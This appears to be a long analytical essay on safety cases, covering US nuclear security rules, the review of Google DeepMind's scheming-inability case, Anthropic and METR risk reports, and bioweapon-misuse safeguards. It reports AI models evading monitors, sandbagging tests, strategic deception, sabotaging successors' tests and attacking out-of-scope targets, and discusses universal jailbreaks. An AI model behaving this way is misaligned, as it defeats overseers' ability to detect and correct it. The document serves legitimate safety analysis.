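The NRC gives several reasons for letting the rule lapse. The agency never considered it necessary for "adequate protection", the basic legal standard, and adopted it in 2009 as an extra improvement. Another regulation, 10 CFR 50.155, already requires operators to plan for losing large areas of a plant to explosions and fire. Critics replied that this regulation covers the response to a crash, not the reactor's design. The NRC acknowledged that the two rules have "slightly different objectives".

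The NRC also argues that better airport security and hardened cockpits have made a deliberate crash "significantly less likely". This argument relies on likelihood, which the requirement had excluded. The claim is plausible, but the NRC gives no estimate, and US airlines had fitted reinforced cockpit doors by 2003, six years before the rule. The protection also depends on airlines and airports, which a reactor designer does not control.

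The NRC's argument about cost is stronger. In 2009 it expected mostly large reactors with thick containment buildings, for which the main expense would be the analysis. Many newer designs are smaller and may not need such a building, so protecting them against an aircraft would cost much more. The NRC says that their passive safety features and smaller size partly make up for the weaker structure. But a designer has to analyse a crash to find out whether they do, and that analysis matters most for the designs with the least inherent protection.

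If the rule lapses, plants that already comply will keep their aircraft analysis as part of the basis for their licences, but owners can then change the protective features under the NRC's general procedure for plant changes. New applicants will still have to assess accidental crashes. The NRC has already left the aircraft requirement out of Part 53.

### The security rule proposed in June 2026

The NRC has also proposed rewriting most of its physical security rules for reactors. The proposal, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), would keep the design basis threat as the standard but would let some plants avoid most of the requirements. Its central idea is the "achievable target set", a set of equipment that the specified attackers could disable and whose loss would lead to a release above a dose limit, which staff could not prevent even after the attackers had been stopped.

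For example, a small reactor might contain so little radioactive material that the dose would stay below the limit no matter what the specified attackers destroyed. An operator that could show this without relying on guards, alarms or staff action would be exempt from most of the physical security rules, though other requirements, such as those on cybersecurity, could still apply. An operator that relies on any of those measures would still need a security programme to ensure that they work.

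This is an exclusion based on consequences, like leaving out a toxic gas release because the largest possible one would be harmless. The NRC avoids an obvious mistake by making the operator leave active safeguards out of the calculation. But the exclusion depends on which attackers the design basis threat specifies. A stronger group might cause a release that those attackers could not, and the plant might have no guards to stop it.

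The NRC would remove the minimum of ten armed responders for plants that still need a security force and let each operator justify its own number. Operators could rely partly on the police, or entirely if the Commission approves in advance. Each guard would have to take part in a full mock attack once every three years instead of once a year, although the plant would still hold at least one a year. The NRC would also replace "high assurance" with "reasonable assurance", two terms it has treated as equivalent since 2016.

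The NRC estimates that the whole proposal, which also covers drug testing and other matters, would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2026) argues that the rule's clear objective is to save reactor owners money. McGuire, for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, supports the flexible approach as a responsible way to regulate advanced reactors. Both could be right, since removing guards saves money whether or not a reactor needs them.

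Comments on the proposed security rule closed on 27 July 2026. A May 2025 executive order gave the NRC 18 months to finalise its revised rules, according to Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The security rule still seems to have been a proposal in October 2026, when ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under that order.

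### Whether the threat follows what operators can afford

A private company cannot be expected to fight an army, so the government has to limit which attacks a plant must defend against. The danger is that it will decide what guards can handle and present that as an assessment of the threat. The NRC staff's plans for force-on-force exercises show how this could happen. The staff intend to adopt an industry-developed scoring system that limits how many features of the design basis threat the mock attackers can use in one exercise. King says the limit would keep scenarios "reasonable for a private security force to defend against".

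The staff say that the system would use intelligence to focus on the most probable features. They concede that people may think the exercises no longer test the full threat. That concern is justified because real attackers would not keep to the exercise's limit. Choosing the most probable features also means screening by frequency again, now among the features of the threat. An exercise may need a limit to be practical, but winning it would then show only that the guards can defeat the limited attack.

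Operators do not have to show that anyone would stop threats above the line. A US rule from 1967 excuses them from designing a plant to withstand attacks by an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or anyone else. The police, the armed forces and the intelligence services are supposed to deal with such attacks, but they do not have to submit a security case for each plant. If operators replace their own guards with police, the police will have to help defend against threats both below and above the line, and they might be busy elsewhere during a wider attack.

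The plans required by 10 CFR 50.155 cover part of this gap. They assume the loss of a large area of the plant, so they can help after an attack of any size. The NRC considers these plans, but not the aircraft rule, necessary for adequate protection. However, the plans depend on surviving equipment and on staff who can still move around the site, and the operator cannot count on either while armed attackers remain inside.

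## Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to cause severe harm

Nuclear operators must plan for insiders, people with legitimate access who work against the plant. AI developers face a similar danger from their own models. A model is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developer did not intend, and it is scheming if it does so covertly. Developers let their models write code and do research, so a scheming model inside the company would have much of an employee's access.

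In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, which included a safety case for the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that even if the model were misaligned, it would lack the abilities it needed to cause severe harm by scheming. They did not try to show that the model was aligned, which is very hard to test. Nearly a year later, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) published an outside assessment of the argument, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

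### The argument

The safety case has three main claims:

1. A misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have top human-level stealth.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have basic situational awareness.

Stealth here means the ability to get around human oversight unnoticed. Situational awareness is a model's ability to work out and use relevant facts about its own deployment, such as which systems it can reach. If the first claim is true, either of the other two is enough to exclude the hazard, and Google DeepMind argued for both.

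Google DeepMind reached the first claim by considering three ways a model might do serious damage: sabotaging code, research or people's decisions. To decide how much stealth this would take, it compared the model with an employee. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company. If the company oversees its models at least as closely, a model would have to be as stealthy as those people. For situational awareness, Google DeepMind cited papers by Cotra (2022) and Ngo and colleagues (2024) as evidence of an expert consensus.

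The comparison with employees makes this inability argument depend on a safeguard. The stealth a model needs depends on how well people monitor it, so if Google relaxed its oversight, the first claim would weaken without any change in the model. For this reason, some reviewers were unsure whether they were reading an inability argument or a control argument.

The first claim is also a single point of failure. Suppose claims 2 and 3 each have a 10% chance of being wrong, independently, so that both are wrong only 1% of the time. If claim 1 also has a 10% chance of being wrong, the argument fails about 11% of the time, and better tests of the model would hardly reduce that.

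### The tests and the scores

Google DeepMind supported claims 2 and 3 with 16 tests, five of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In the stealth tests, the model had to reach a devious objective without raising suspicion. In one, it acted as a customer support agent that could work faster by breaking rules, while a separate system made occasional checks. Others tested whether the model could hide the traces of an action, get prohibited content past a monitor, or steer a person towards a bad decision.

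Most of the situational awareness tests gave the model a task it could complete only by finding and changing a restriction in its own settings. In one, the model had to raise a limit on the length of its output to complete the task.

Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than people on the stealth tests and failed the situational awareness tests. But the stealth results were mixed, since models in the test on steering decisions swayed people without being detected 35–56% of the time. Google DeepMind also acknowledged that it had few human results for comparison, that those results were noisy, and that some of its thresholds were "somewhat arbitrary".

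Google DeepMind reused the tests on its next model, Gemini 3 Pro. The model solved three of the eleven situational awareness tests and one of the four stealth tests, according to the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). It scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on many of the tests but made notable gains on two of the situational awareness tests.

Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro 50 attempts at each test. If a model fails all 50, its true success rate could still be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence. A rate that low matters less for stealth than for most abilities, because a schemer that succeeds once in 20 attempts gets caught the other 19 times. Such a rate would matter more if the failures looked like ordinary mistakes and nobody investigated them.

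### How the reviewers worked

Six people each spent about one day a week for three months reviewing the Gemini 2.5 Pro safety case, or roughly four months of work for one person. Between them they knew safety engineering, AI governance and AI testing, although some had not worked on safety cases before. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified the meaning of the top-level claim before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

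The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, an approach they took from Nancy Leveson, a critic of safety cases. Each reviewer first read the case alone, so that the team would not settle too early on the same objections. They then checked the logic and the evidence, made their own list of ways the model could cause harm, and wrote three counter-cases against the parts the argument depended on most.

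Barrett and colleagues praised Google DeepMind for publishing the case and for making its argument unusually explicit. They could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide whether to release Gemini 2.5 Pro or meant it only as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision. That standard is harsh if the case was only research, but the model card, which describes the released model, cites the case.

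### Criticisms that damage the argument

The most serious criticism is of the claim about stealth, which assumes that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers gave two main counter-examples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Neither case required stealth, because the staff had privileged access and the ordinary checks failed.

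Knight Capital is the weaker example, because the reviewers had defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, and its loss was well below $1 billion. Both events were also accidents, so Google DeepMind could reply that its premise is about sabotage, and that oversight is better at stopping saboteurs than honest mistakes. That reply is not very reassuring, because if one bad update can get through by accident, a deliberate one might also get through without top human-level stealth.

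The reviewers also briefly mention the French bank Société Générale, which lost about €4.9 billion in 2008 because one of its traders had built up huge unauthorised positions. This case is closer to scheming, because he concealed his trades. It contradicts the premise that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm. However, it also fits Google DeepMind's view that a saboteur needs some stealth, though it doesn't show how much.

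The claim about situational awareness has a similar weakness. A deployed model gets instructions, documents, tools and sometimes a memory of earlier sessions. These can supply facts about its surroundings that it lacked in the tests, so it might not need to work them out itself. The reviewers therefore wanted Google DeepMind to test the whole deployed system. They also found that the cited papers did not establish how much awareness severe harm requires. Ngo and colleagues discuss kinds of misalignment that need no situational awareness, such as a model learning to exploit flaws in how its trainers reward it.

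In one of the reviewers' scenarios, an engineer lets a coding model change live systems. The model submits a change with a plausible summary, the automatic checks pass, and a colleague approves it without seeing that it makes an outage more likely. Later the change causes a chain of failures for cloud customers, such as hospitals and airlines. The model would need coding ability for this, but not stealth or situational awareness. The reviewers considered the scenario moderately plausible unless Google had further protections. The paper's top-level claim isn't limited to scheming, although most of the paper is about scheming. Google DeepMind could exclude the scenario by adding that limit, but someone would then have to assess it elsewhere.

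### How much the failed tests prove

Failing a test is strong evidence of inability only if a model with the ability would probably have passed. Suppose someone initially thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack an ability, and that a model without it would fail the test 95% of the time. If a model with the ability would fail only 10% of the time, a failure raises the probability of inability from 50% to about 90%. If it would fail 60% of the time, because the test is badly designed or the model does not try, the probability rises only to about 61%.

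The reviewers made this kind of comparison without numbers because they thought numbers would be too subjective. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities as the tests defined them, and weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real deployment. Only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support. Two others, including the one on steering decisions, were weak evidence against Google DeepMind's claim.

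The eleven situational awareness tests also overlapped. Nine tested whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. If each independent failure multiplied the odds that the model lacked the ability by 1.5, eleven failures would multiply them by about 86, but three would multiply them by only about 3.4.

A model might also fail the tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This would be a common-cause failure, because one deceptive strategy could make both sets of tests misleading. Sandbagging is hardest to rule out in the models that matter most, since a model needs some situational awareness to recognise a test and some stealth to underperform convincingly. The reviewers objected that the 2025 case included no argument that the model wasn't sandbagging.

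Google DeepMind looked for sandbagging in Gemini 3 Pro, using automatic checks and reading transcripts by hand. It found none, but in a number of transcripts the model showed clear awareness of being in an artificial environment. This is at least a partial form of the awareness that the tests are meant to rule out.

### Criticisms that ask for more documentation

The reviewers also criticized the paper for not defining severe harm. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind had described it as harm significant to humanity as a whole, but left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers argued that a developer still has to state which harms its own safety case covers. They also found no hazard log, no target for the remaining risk and no rating of how critical the system was. Google may have some of these documents but not have published them.

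The argument covered "internal deployment", but the paper did not explain whether that meant deployment within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Search. Specifying the scope would answer this criticism but could reveal a bigger problem, because oversight that works for a few research teams might not work across a company whose software billions of people use.

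Google DeepMind assesses misuse and misalignment separately, so both assessments could miss harm that combines the two. The reviewers could not tell from the documents whether the safety case covered such harm. For example, an employee who wanted to damage the company might give a misaligned model passwords and explain the internal systems to it. The model would then need less situational awareness, and the employee could help conceal its actions.

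The review does not include a reply from Google DeepMind. The reviewers list 20 objections to the logic of the case and note that Google DeepMind had already raised ten of them, for example that a model may work too fast for people to check, or that, to save money, the company may oversee models less strictly than staff. Google DeepMind still expected the case to hold in the near future. It did not estimate how much risk these doubts left or explain why that risk was acceptable, and the reviewers thought that a deployment decision would need both.

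A later paper, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), notes the same problem in an example safety case for a company called RobotCorp, where the scheming inability branch does not prove that every route to harm requires stealth and situational awareness. The complete RobotCorp case fixes this by examining each route separately and adding controls. This is probably the best way to repair Google DeepMind's argument too, but the argument would then no longer rest on inability alone.

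### How inability arguments expire

Google DeepMind limited its case to Gemini 2.5 Pro and its immediate successors within four months. The limit was sensible, but the reviewers objected that the company had not tied it to anything measurable. Models can improve a lot in four months. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that the length of cyber tasks leading models can complete with 80% reliability was doubling about every 4.7 months.

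Developers also work to create some of the abilities that a model must lack for the argument to hold. An assistant is more useful if it understands its setting, plans ahead and can tell what its user believes. At Three Mile Island and Fukushima, the hazard stayed much the same while knowledge about it improved. An AI developer changes the hazard with every new model, so it has a better idea than a reactor operator of when it will need to review its decision to exclude that hazard.

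If a misaligned model helps write the software that tests and monitors its successors, it could make those tests less reliable, and the company might then wrongly conclude that the next model is unable to cause harm. The reviewers rated this scenario's plausibility as low to moderate, but rising.

An inability argument can quickly become unusable, as it can for cyber attacks. In November 2024, Goemans and colleagues proposed a template for such an argument in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. The developer first lists the ways a model could increase the risk of cyber attacks. For each one, it designs tasks that a dangerous model should be able to do, then sets the test conditions, such as which tools the model gets. If the model fails the tasks, the developer argues that the model cannot add an unacceptable risk.

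A year later, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in Google DeepMind's original cyber benchmark. Google DeepMind had added 13 harder challenges, and the model solved none of them from start to finish. The company concluded that the model had passed its alert threshold, which serves as an early warning, but not reached the critical level. The original challenges could no longer show that a model lacked the ability to cause severe harm, so arguments for inability had to rely more on the new ones.

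The result also depends on how many attempts and which tools the testers give the model. Google DeepMind counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once. It allowed 10 to 30 attempts for some earlier models and 75 for Gemini 3 Pro, which also got more tools. A model that solves a challenge in 2% of attempts has an 18% chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts and a 78% chance in 75. An older model that seemed unable to attack anything might therefore have seemed more capable with more attempts.

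By September 2026, at least one developer, OpenAI, could no longer use the 2024 template for its strongest model. OpenAI had first treated a model as "High" in cyber capability that February, as a precaution (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). In *Path to Astra* (2026), it called GPT-6 Astra its first model at the higher level, "Critical". The UK AI Security Institute tested a version of Astra before release, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra completed an attack through software that its targets relied on in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

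Nobody had asked Astra to carry out that attack, and the targets were outside the scope of its task. The result is therefore relevant to both misalignment and cyber misuse, which developers often assess separately. OpenAI now has to argue that its safeguards work, but the developer of a weaker model might still be able to use the template.

### Google DeepMind's approach since 2025

Google DeepMind still argues that its models are unable to cause severe harm. Version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, had only exploratory thresholds for misalignment and no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, the company repeated the claim that severe harm requires both stealth at the level of top humans and basic situational awareness.

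Google DeepMind also relied on this argument when outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. The company's experts accepted that users might sometimes encounter deceptive behaviour, but judged severe harm very unlikely because the model lacked enough stealth and situational awareness. If they were wrong about those abilities, the company misjudged a danger for which it already had evidence.

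In the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, Google DeepMind relies on its frontier safety results for the more capable Gemini 3 Pro instead of repeating the tests. It argues that a weaker model is unlikely to reach a threshold that a stronger one did not. This saves work and is usually reasonable, but general ability is an imperfect guide to stealth and situational awareness. Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on many tests of these skills, although it is newer and generally more capable.

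In April 2026, Google DeepMind revised its *Frontier Safety Framework*. Under the new version, 3.1, the company accepts the risk from a model that reaches none of the framework's thresholds, because such a model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to serious harm. Inability is therefore the company's standard reason for releasing a model without further mitigation.

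Version 3.1 also has a firmer rule for when the argument that a model is unable to cause severe harm no longer holds. It sets a "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness, below the "critical" levels at which the company expects severe harm. A model reaches this level if it could get around basic oversight and use enough knowledge of its setting that Google DeepMind can no longer rule out a significant loss of human control. The company must then periodically assess the remaining risk, including the risk from important uses inside Google. It may consider whether the model is inclined to cause harm as well as whether it can, and may add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

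The tracked level improves on exploratory thresholds that had no criteria for accepting the risk. But the company requires a full safety case only at a critical level, and the critical levels in this area now depend on how far a model can speed up or automate AI research. A model could therefore become good at stealth without requiring a full safety case. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new levels but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

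### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

In a pilot report on sabotage, Anthropic (2025) based its argument about misalignment on more than inability. It claimed that its models were weak at deception on complex tasks and that they had no consistent dangerous goals. Anthropic supported the second claim with an alignment audit, in which investigators look for signs of such goals. It also described its monitoring and examined specific routes to catastrophe, including a model deliberately doing poor work on safety research.

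This gives the company other evidence to rely on when models become better at deception. But the parts are not independent, because an audit is more convincing when the model is bad at deceiving auditors. An improvement in deception would therefore weaken the evidence about goals too. Anthropic considered whether deception could have distorted its findings, and admitted that it lacked high confidence that its tests had brought out the models' full abilities.

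METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report. Unlike the team that examined the Gemini case, it saw unredacted drafts and other material. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic judged the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to be "very low but not negligible", whereas Google DeepMind's top-level claim was that its model could not cause severe harm. Anthropic's claim is easier to defend because a single counter-example does not refute it, but readers must still decide whether a very low risk is low enough.

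The reviewers still had to trust Anthropic to answer many of their questions in good faith. Such a review can find a weak argument, but it would have more trouble detecting that a developer had withheld evidence.

METR assessed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved the report in places.

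METR had more specific objections to a later Anthropic report on the risk that models will automate AI research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR questioned the use of a survey because its own research had shown how difficult it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially, and so add to the risk, before automating it completely. A developer that tests only for full automation could therefore exclude the hazard too early.

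That report applies to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR points out that it does not cover the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, so Anthropic needs a separate argument for that model.

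## Safeguards against biological misuse of AI models

In 2025, three leading developers stopped relying on the argument that some of their strongest models were unable to help people make biological weapons. Their tests could no longer show that the models were harmless, so they added safeguards as a precaution, although none of them had shown that its model was dangerous.

### The decisions of 2025

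In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its "ASL-3" protections, a stricter set of measures against misuse and model theft. According to *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the company had not yet determined whether Opus 4 had reached the capability threshold that requires them. Its policy also requires the protections when it has not yet established that a model is far enough below that threshold. Anthropic had ruled out this risk for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. It later explained that, because Opus 4 had better test results, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop biological weapons.

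OpenAI also applied stronger safeguards to ChatGPT agent, a version of its assistant that carries out tasks on a computer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) record in *International AI Safety Report, Second Key Update* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all took this step because tests before release could not rule out that their new models might help someone create a biological weapon. These companies responded to doubt by adding protection, whereas American regulators had left Class 9 reactor accidents out of their reviews without any analysis to show that such accidents were rare.

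Anthropic aimed its protections at universal jailbreaks and did not try to stop narrower jailbreaks or withhold single facts that are easy to find elsewhere. The company reasoned that making a weapon takes many steps, so an attacker needs reliable help over weeks. That is plausible for a beginner, but someone who already knows most of the steps might need only one or two answers, and these protections might not stop that person.

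Anthropic's main safeguard is a set of real-time classifiers. It also runs slower, more powerful classifiers afterwards to find jailbreaks that got through, pays outsiders who report universal jailbreaks, and hires companies to watch public forums and black markets for them. It exempts some users from the real-time classifiers' blocking after checking their organisations and security.

### One threshold reached and a higher one not

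By June 2026, Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

In its June system card, the document that describes a new model and its tests, Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The card also covers Claude Fable 5, the same model with additional safeguards for general release. Anthropic reached the same conclusions about Claude Opus 5 in July and Mythos 5.1 in September. It then released Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a CB-1 model with the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5. Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that the weaker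 Claude Sonnet 5 gave limited help to people who could not otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons.

Anthropic admits that it is hard to be fully confident that a model has reached CB-1, but it doesn't need to be, because it applies the safeguards anyway. If the model is in fact weaker, the classifiers block some harmless questions. Anthropic excludes CB-2, however, and a mistake about that could leave a more serious hazard without adequate protection. It calls the CB-2 judgement "much less clear and obvious" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models.

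### The evidence for the CB-2 exclusion

The strongest evidence against the exclusion came from an exercise on a harmless problem. Anthropic asked six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, to design a way to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, but two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. The work took 16 hours, and the graders estimated that it would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools.

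With only six teams, generalists would take the top two places one time in five by chance if the two groups were equally good, so the exercise can't show that generalists with the model are better than specialists with it. But specialists would normally be expected to win easily, so even a draw would suggest that the model had made up for missing expertise, which is what CB-2 is about. Experts who tested the model on weapons-related questions also called it the strongest they had evaluated, and several said it did work they would otherwise have asked a specialist consultant to do.

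Anthropic bases the exclusion mainly on two weaknesses in the model. The model combined and extended published knowledge well but rarely produced ideas that reviewers thought were new, and its designs were often too complicated. It also had poor strategic judgement. It sometimes identified a flaw in the user's plan but followed the plan anyway, and it failed to account for how small errors add up over a long project. In a separate trial, five three-person teams used the model to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, and every plan had critical gaps.

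Anthropic also lists as a limitation that it could not test in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work. This does not belong with the other two limitations, because it is a gap in the evidence, whereas poor judgement is a weakness of the model. The untested designs might work, so the missing experiment doesn't support a claim that the model is incapable. Anthropic also expects that better prompts and tools would fix some other faults, such as invented citations and forgotten instructions. A skilled team could make those improvements itself after release.

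The exclusion also depends on how the threshold is worded. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy changed the definition of CB-2 from AI that could "significantly help" threat actors to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, as ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* notes. The new wording is more specific and easier to test. But Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 can probably speed up expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success. Such a model would very likely have crossed the old threshold of significant help.

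In addition to the exclusion, Anthropic gave Fable 5 new classifiers that restrict frontier biology research. In the company's own apps, requests that trigger them go to a less capable model. Vetted researchers can apply for access to the model's full abilities. Anthropic rates the remaining risk from new weapons as low but very uncertain, and higher than for any previous model.

In September 2026, an outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed that this later model probably falls short of CB-2 but criticised the evidence. The judgement depends heavily on human testers, and there may have been fewer than ten, with only three for chemical weapons. The reviewers estimated that human participants in one automated test of biological design had two to ten times the model's resources, so a larger budget might have raised the model's score. They were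 most concerned that Anthropic had reported no outside check of its CB-2 conclusion. Such checks are possible, since SecureBio, an independent evaluator, has assessed several models before release, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

### From red-teaming to expected harm

When a developer accepts that its model could help, it needs an argument that the safeguards are good enough. The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues has four main claims:

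- the assistant does not increase a given class of risk above a threshold;
- it could exceed that threshold only by helping novices along one particular pathway;
- if the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedures, the risk on that pathway stays below the threshold;
- the safeguards will stay in place and remain effective.

The developer first turns its policy's verbal risk levels into numbers, such as expected deaths per year. It aims to bring the risk down to what a less capable model would pose without safeguards.

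It then measures how much effort an attacker needs to get past the safeguards, using a red team as described in the first section. The result depends on who is in the team and what they gain by succeeding. Clymer and colleagues recommend contractors with a record of breaking safeguards, plus members of the public who compete for rewards. The contractors earn a bonus for breaking the safeguards and own no shares in the company, because a shareholder would profit if the safeguards held and the model went on sale. Each should be at least as skilled and well equipped as the attacker in the safety case, a person with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. They may also try the easiest requests first, which a real attacker could not always do.

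Some safeguards need separate tests. If the developer kept banning the red team's accounts, the team would have little time left to look for weaknesses in the classifiers. In the main test, the developer therefore doesn't ban anyone, but tells the testers when it would have banned them and adds to their recorded time. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account. If this takes two days on average, a tester who needed five days to get the answers and would have lost three accounts is recorded as needing eleven days.

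Next, the developer uses the formula for yearly risk from the first section to convert this effort into expected harm. The more time the safeguards add, the more attackers give up. Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind this calculation and say that some are false, although a developer can choose its numbers cautiously enough to compensate. Two of the six are that attackers would make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, and that each attempt is independent of the others.

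Finally, the developer has to keep the estimate current after release, when far more people are looking for weaknesses. The red team keeps searching for them, with access to anything a novice could find or buy. If the estimate approaches the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access to the model. The one-month deadline is arbitrary, and each developer would have to justify its own.

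### How one bypass can defeat the safeguards for everyone

In a hypothetical example, 100 people a year make a serious attempt to cause a biological disaster. Their chance of success is 0.1% without an AI model and 0.5% with unrestricted help from one. The developer's safeguards prevent 90 of the 100 from getting that help.

| Situation | Calculation | Expected successes a year | Added by the model |
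|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 100 × 0.1% | 0.10 | 0 |
| Model without safeguards | 100 × 0.5% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Safeguards deny help to 90 attempts | 90 × 0.1% + 10 × 0.5% | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| One bypass defeats the safeguards for everyone | 100 × 0.5% | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The safeguards remove nine-tenths of the risk that the model adds. With them, the model would cause one extra successful attempt every 25 years instead of one every two and a half years. If someone publishes a bypass that works for every user, the added risk rises tenfold. Safeguards that stopped 99 of every 100 attempts instead of 90 would make no difference if the same bypass defeated them.

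The 90% figure could also mean either that each attacker has a separate 10% chance of getting past the safeguards, or that the safeguards stop everyone for nine years in ten and fail for everyone in the other year. Both cases average 0.14 successes a year over ten years. But in the second case, the developer would probably find nothing wrong when it tested the model before release, and the risk would be concentrated in one year. The developer can't tell from a high red-team score which situation it is in.

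A developer can respond to a shared failure. If it closed the bypass after one month instead of twelve, the risk added over the ten years would fall by a factor of twelve, assuming that attackers benefit only while the bypass is open. The actual reduction would be smaller because people can save the answers they have already obtained.

Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to exceed the threshold, because novices still needed time to use the model's help. A response within one month was therefore fast enough. They acknowledge that a month would be too slow if a bypass let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave this as an open problem. The simulation also assumes that publishing a bypass does not encourage more people to attempt misuse, though it easily could.

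### When the tested safeguards are not switched on

A safety case for safeguards also assumes that the safeguards tested are the ones in use, which was false for part of Anthropic's traffic between May 2025 and April 2026. According to The Next Web, the company disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that its biological classifiers had not run during that period on any conversations on its human feedback platforms, which contractors use to rate and test models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated about 133 million exchanges.

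The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so the monitoring that should have revealed the gap had no record of it. This was a common-cause failure that more thorough testing of the classifiers would not have found. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less skilled attackers covered by CB-1.

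Anthropic later used another of its models to search the conversations. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate tests. Staff read the other 62 and a sample of 30 from the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased the real risk, but it now thinks it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

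In February 2026, while the gap was still open, Anthropic published a risk report that did not consider these platforms. It later found and published its own error, and raised its rating of the risk at that time from very low to low. The mistake resembles the one in the Nimrod safety case, which relied on fire suppression that the aircraft did not have. In both cases, the assessors needed to check whether the protection was present everywhere before asking how well it worked.

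### What a trial with novices found

The example above assumes that the model makes a novice five times as likely to succeed, but nobody knows the real ratio. The best public evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 153 people run between June and August 2025. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of practical experience in the relevant techniques.

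The researchers gave all participants access to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions and set them tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers were switched off, so the trial tested the models' ability to help, not the safeguards.

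Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from the models cutting the success rate by three-quarters to more than doubling it.

The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With the lower rates they saw, they calculate that a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Like the tests in the Gemini safety case, the trial is therefore weak evidence that there is no effect.

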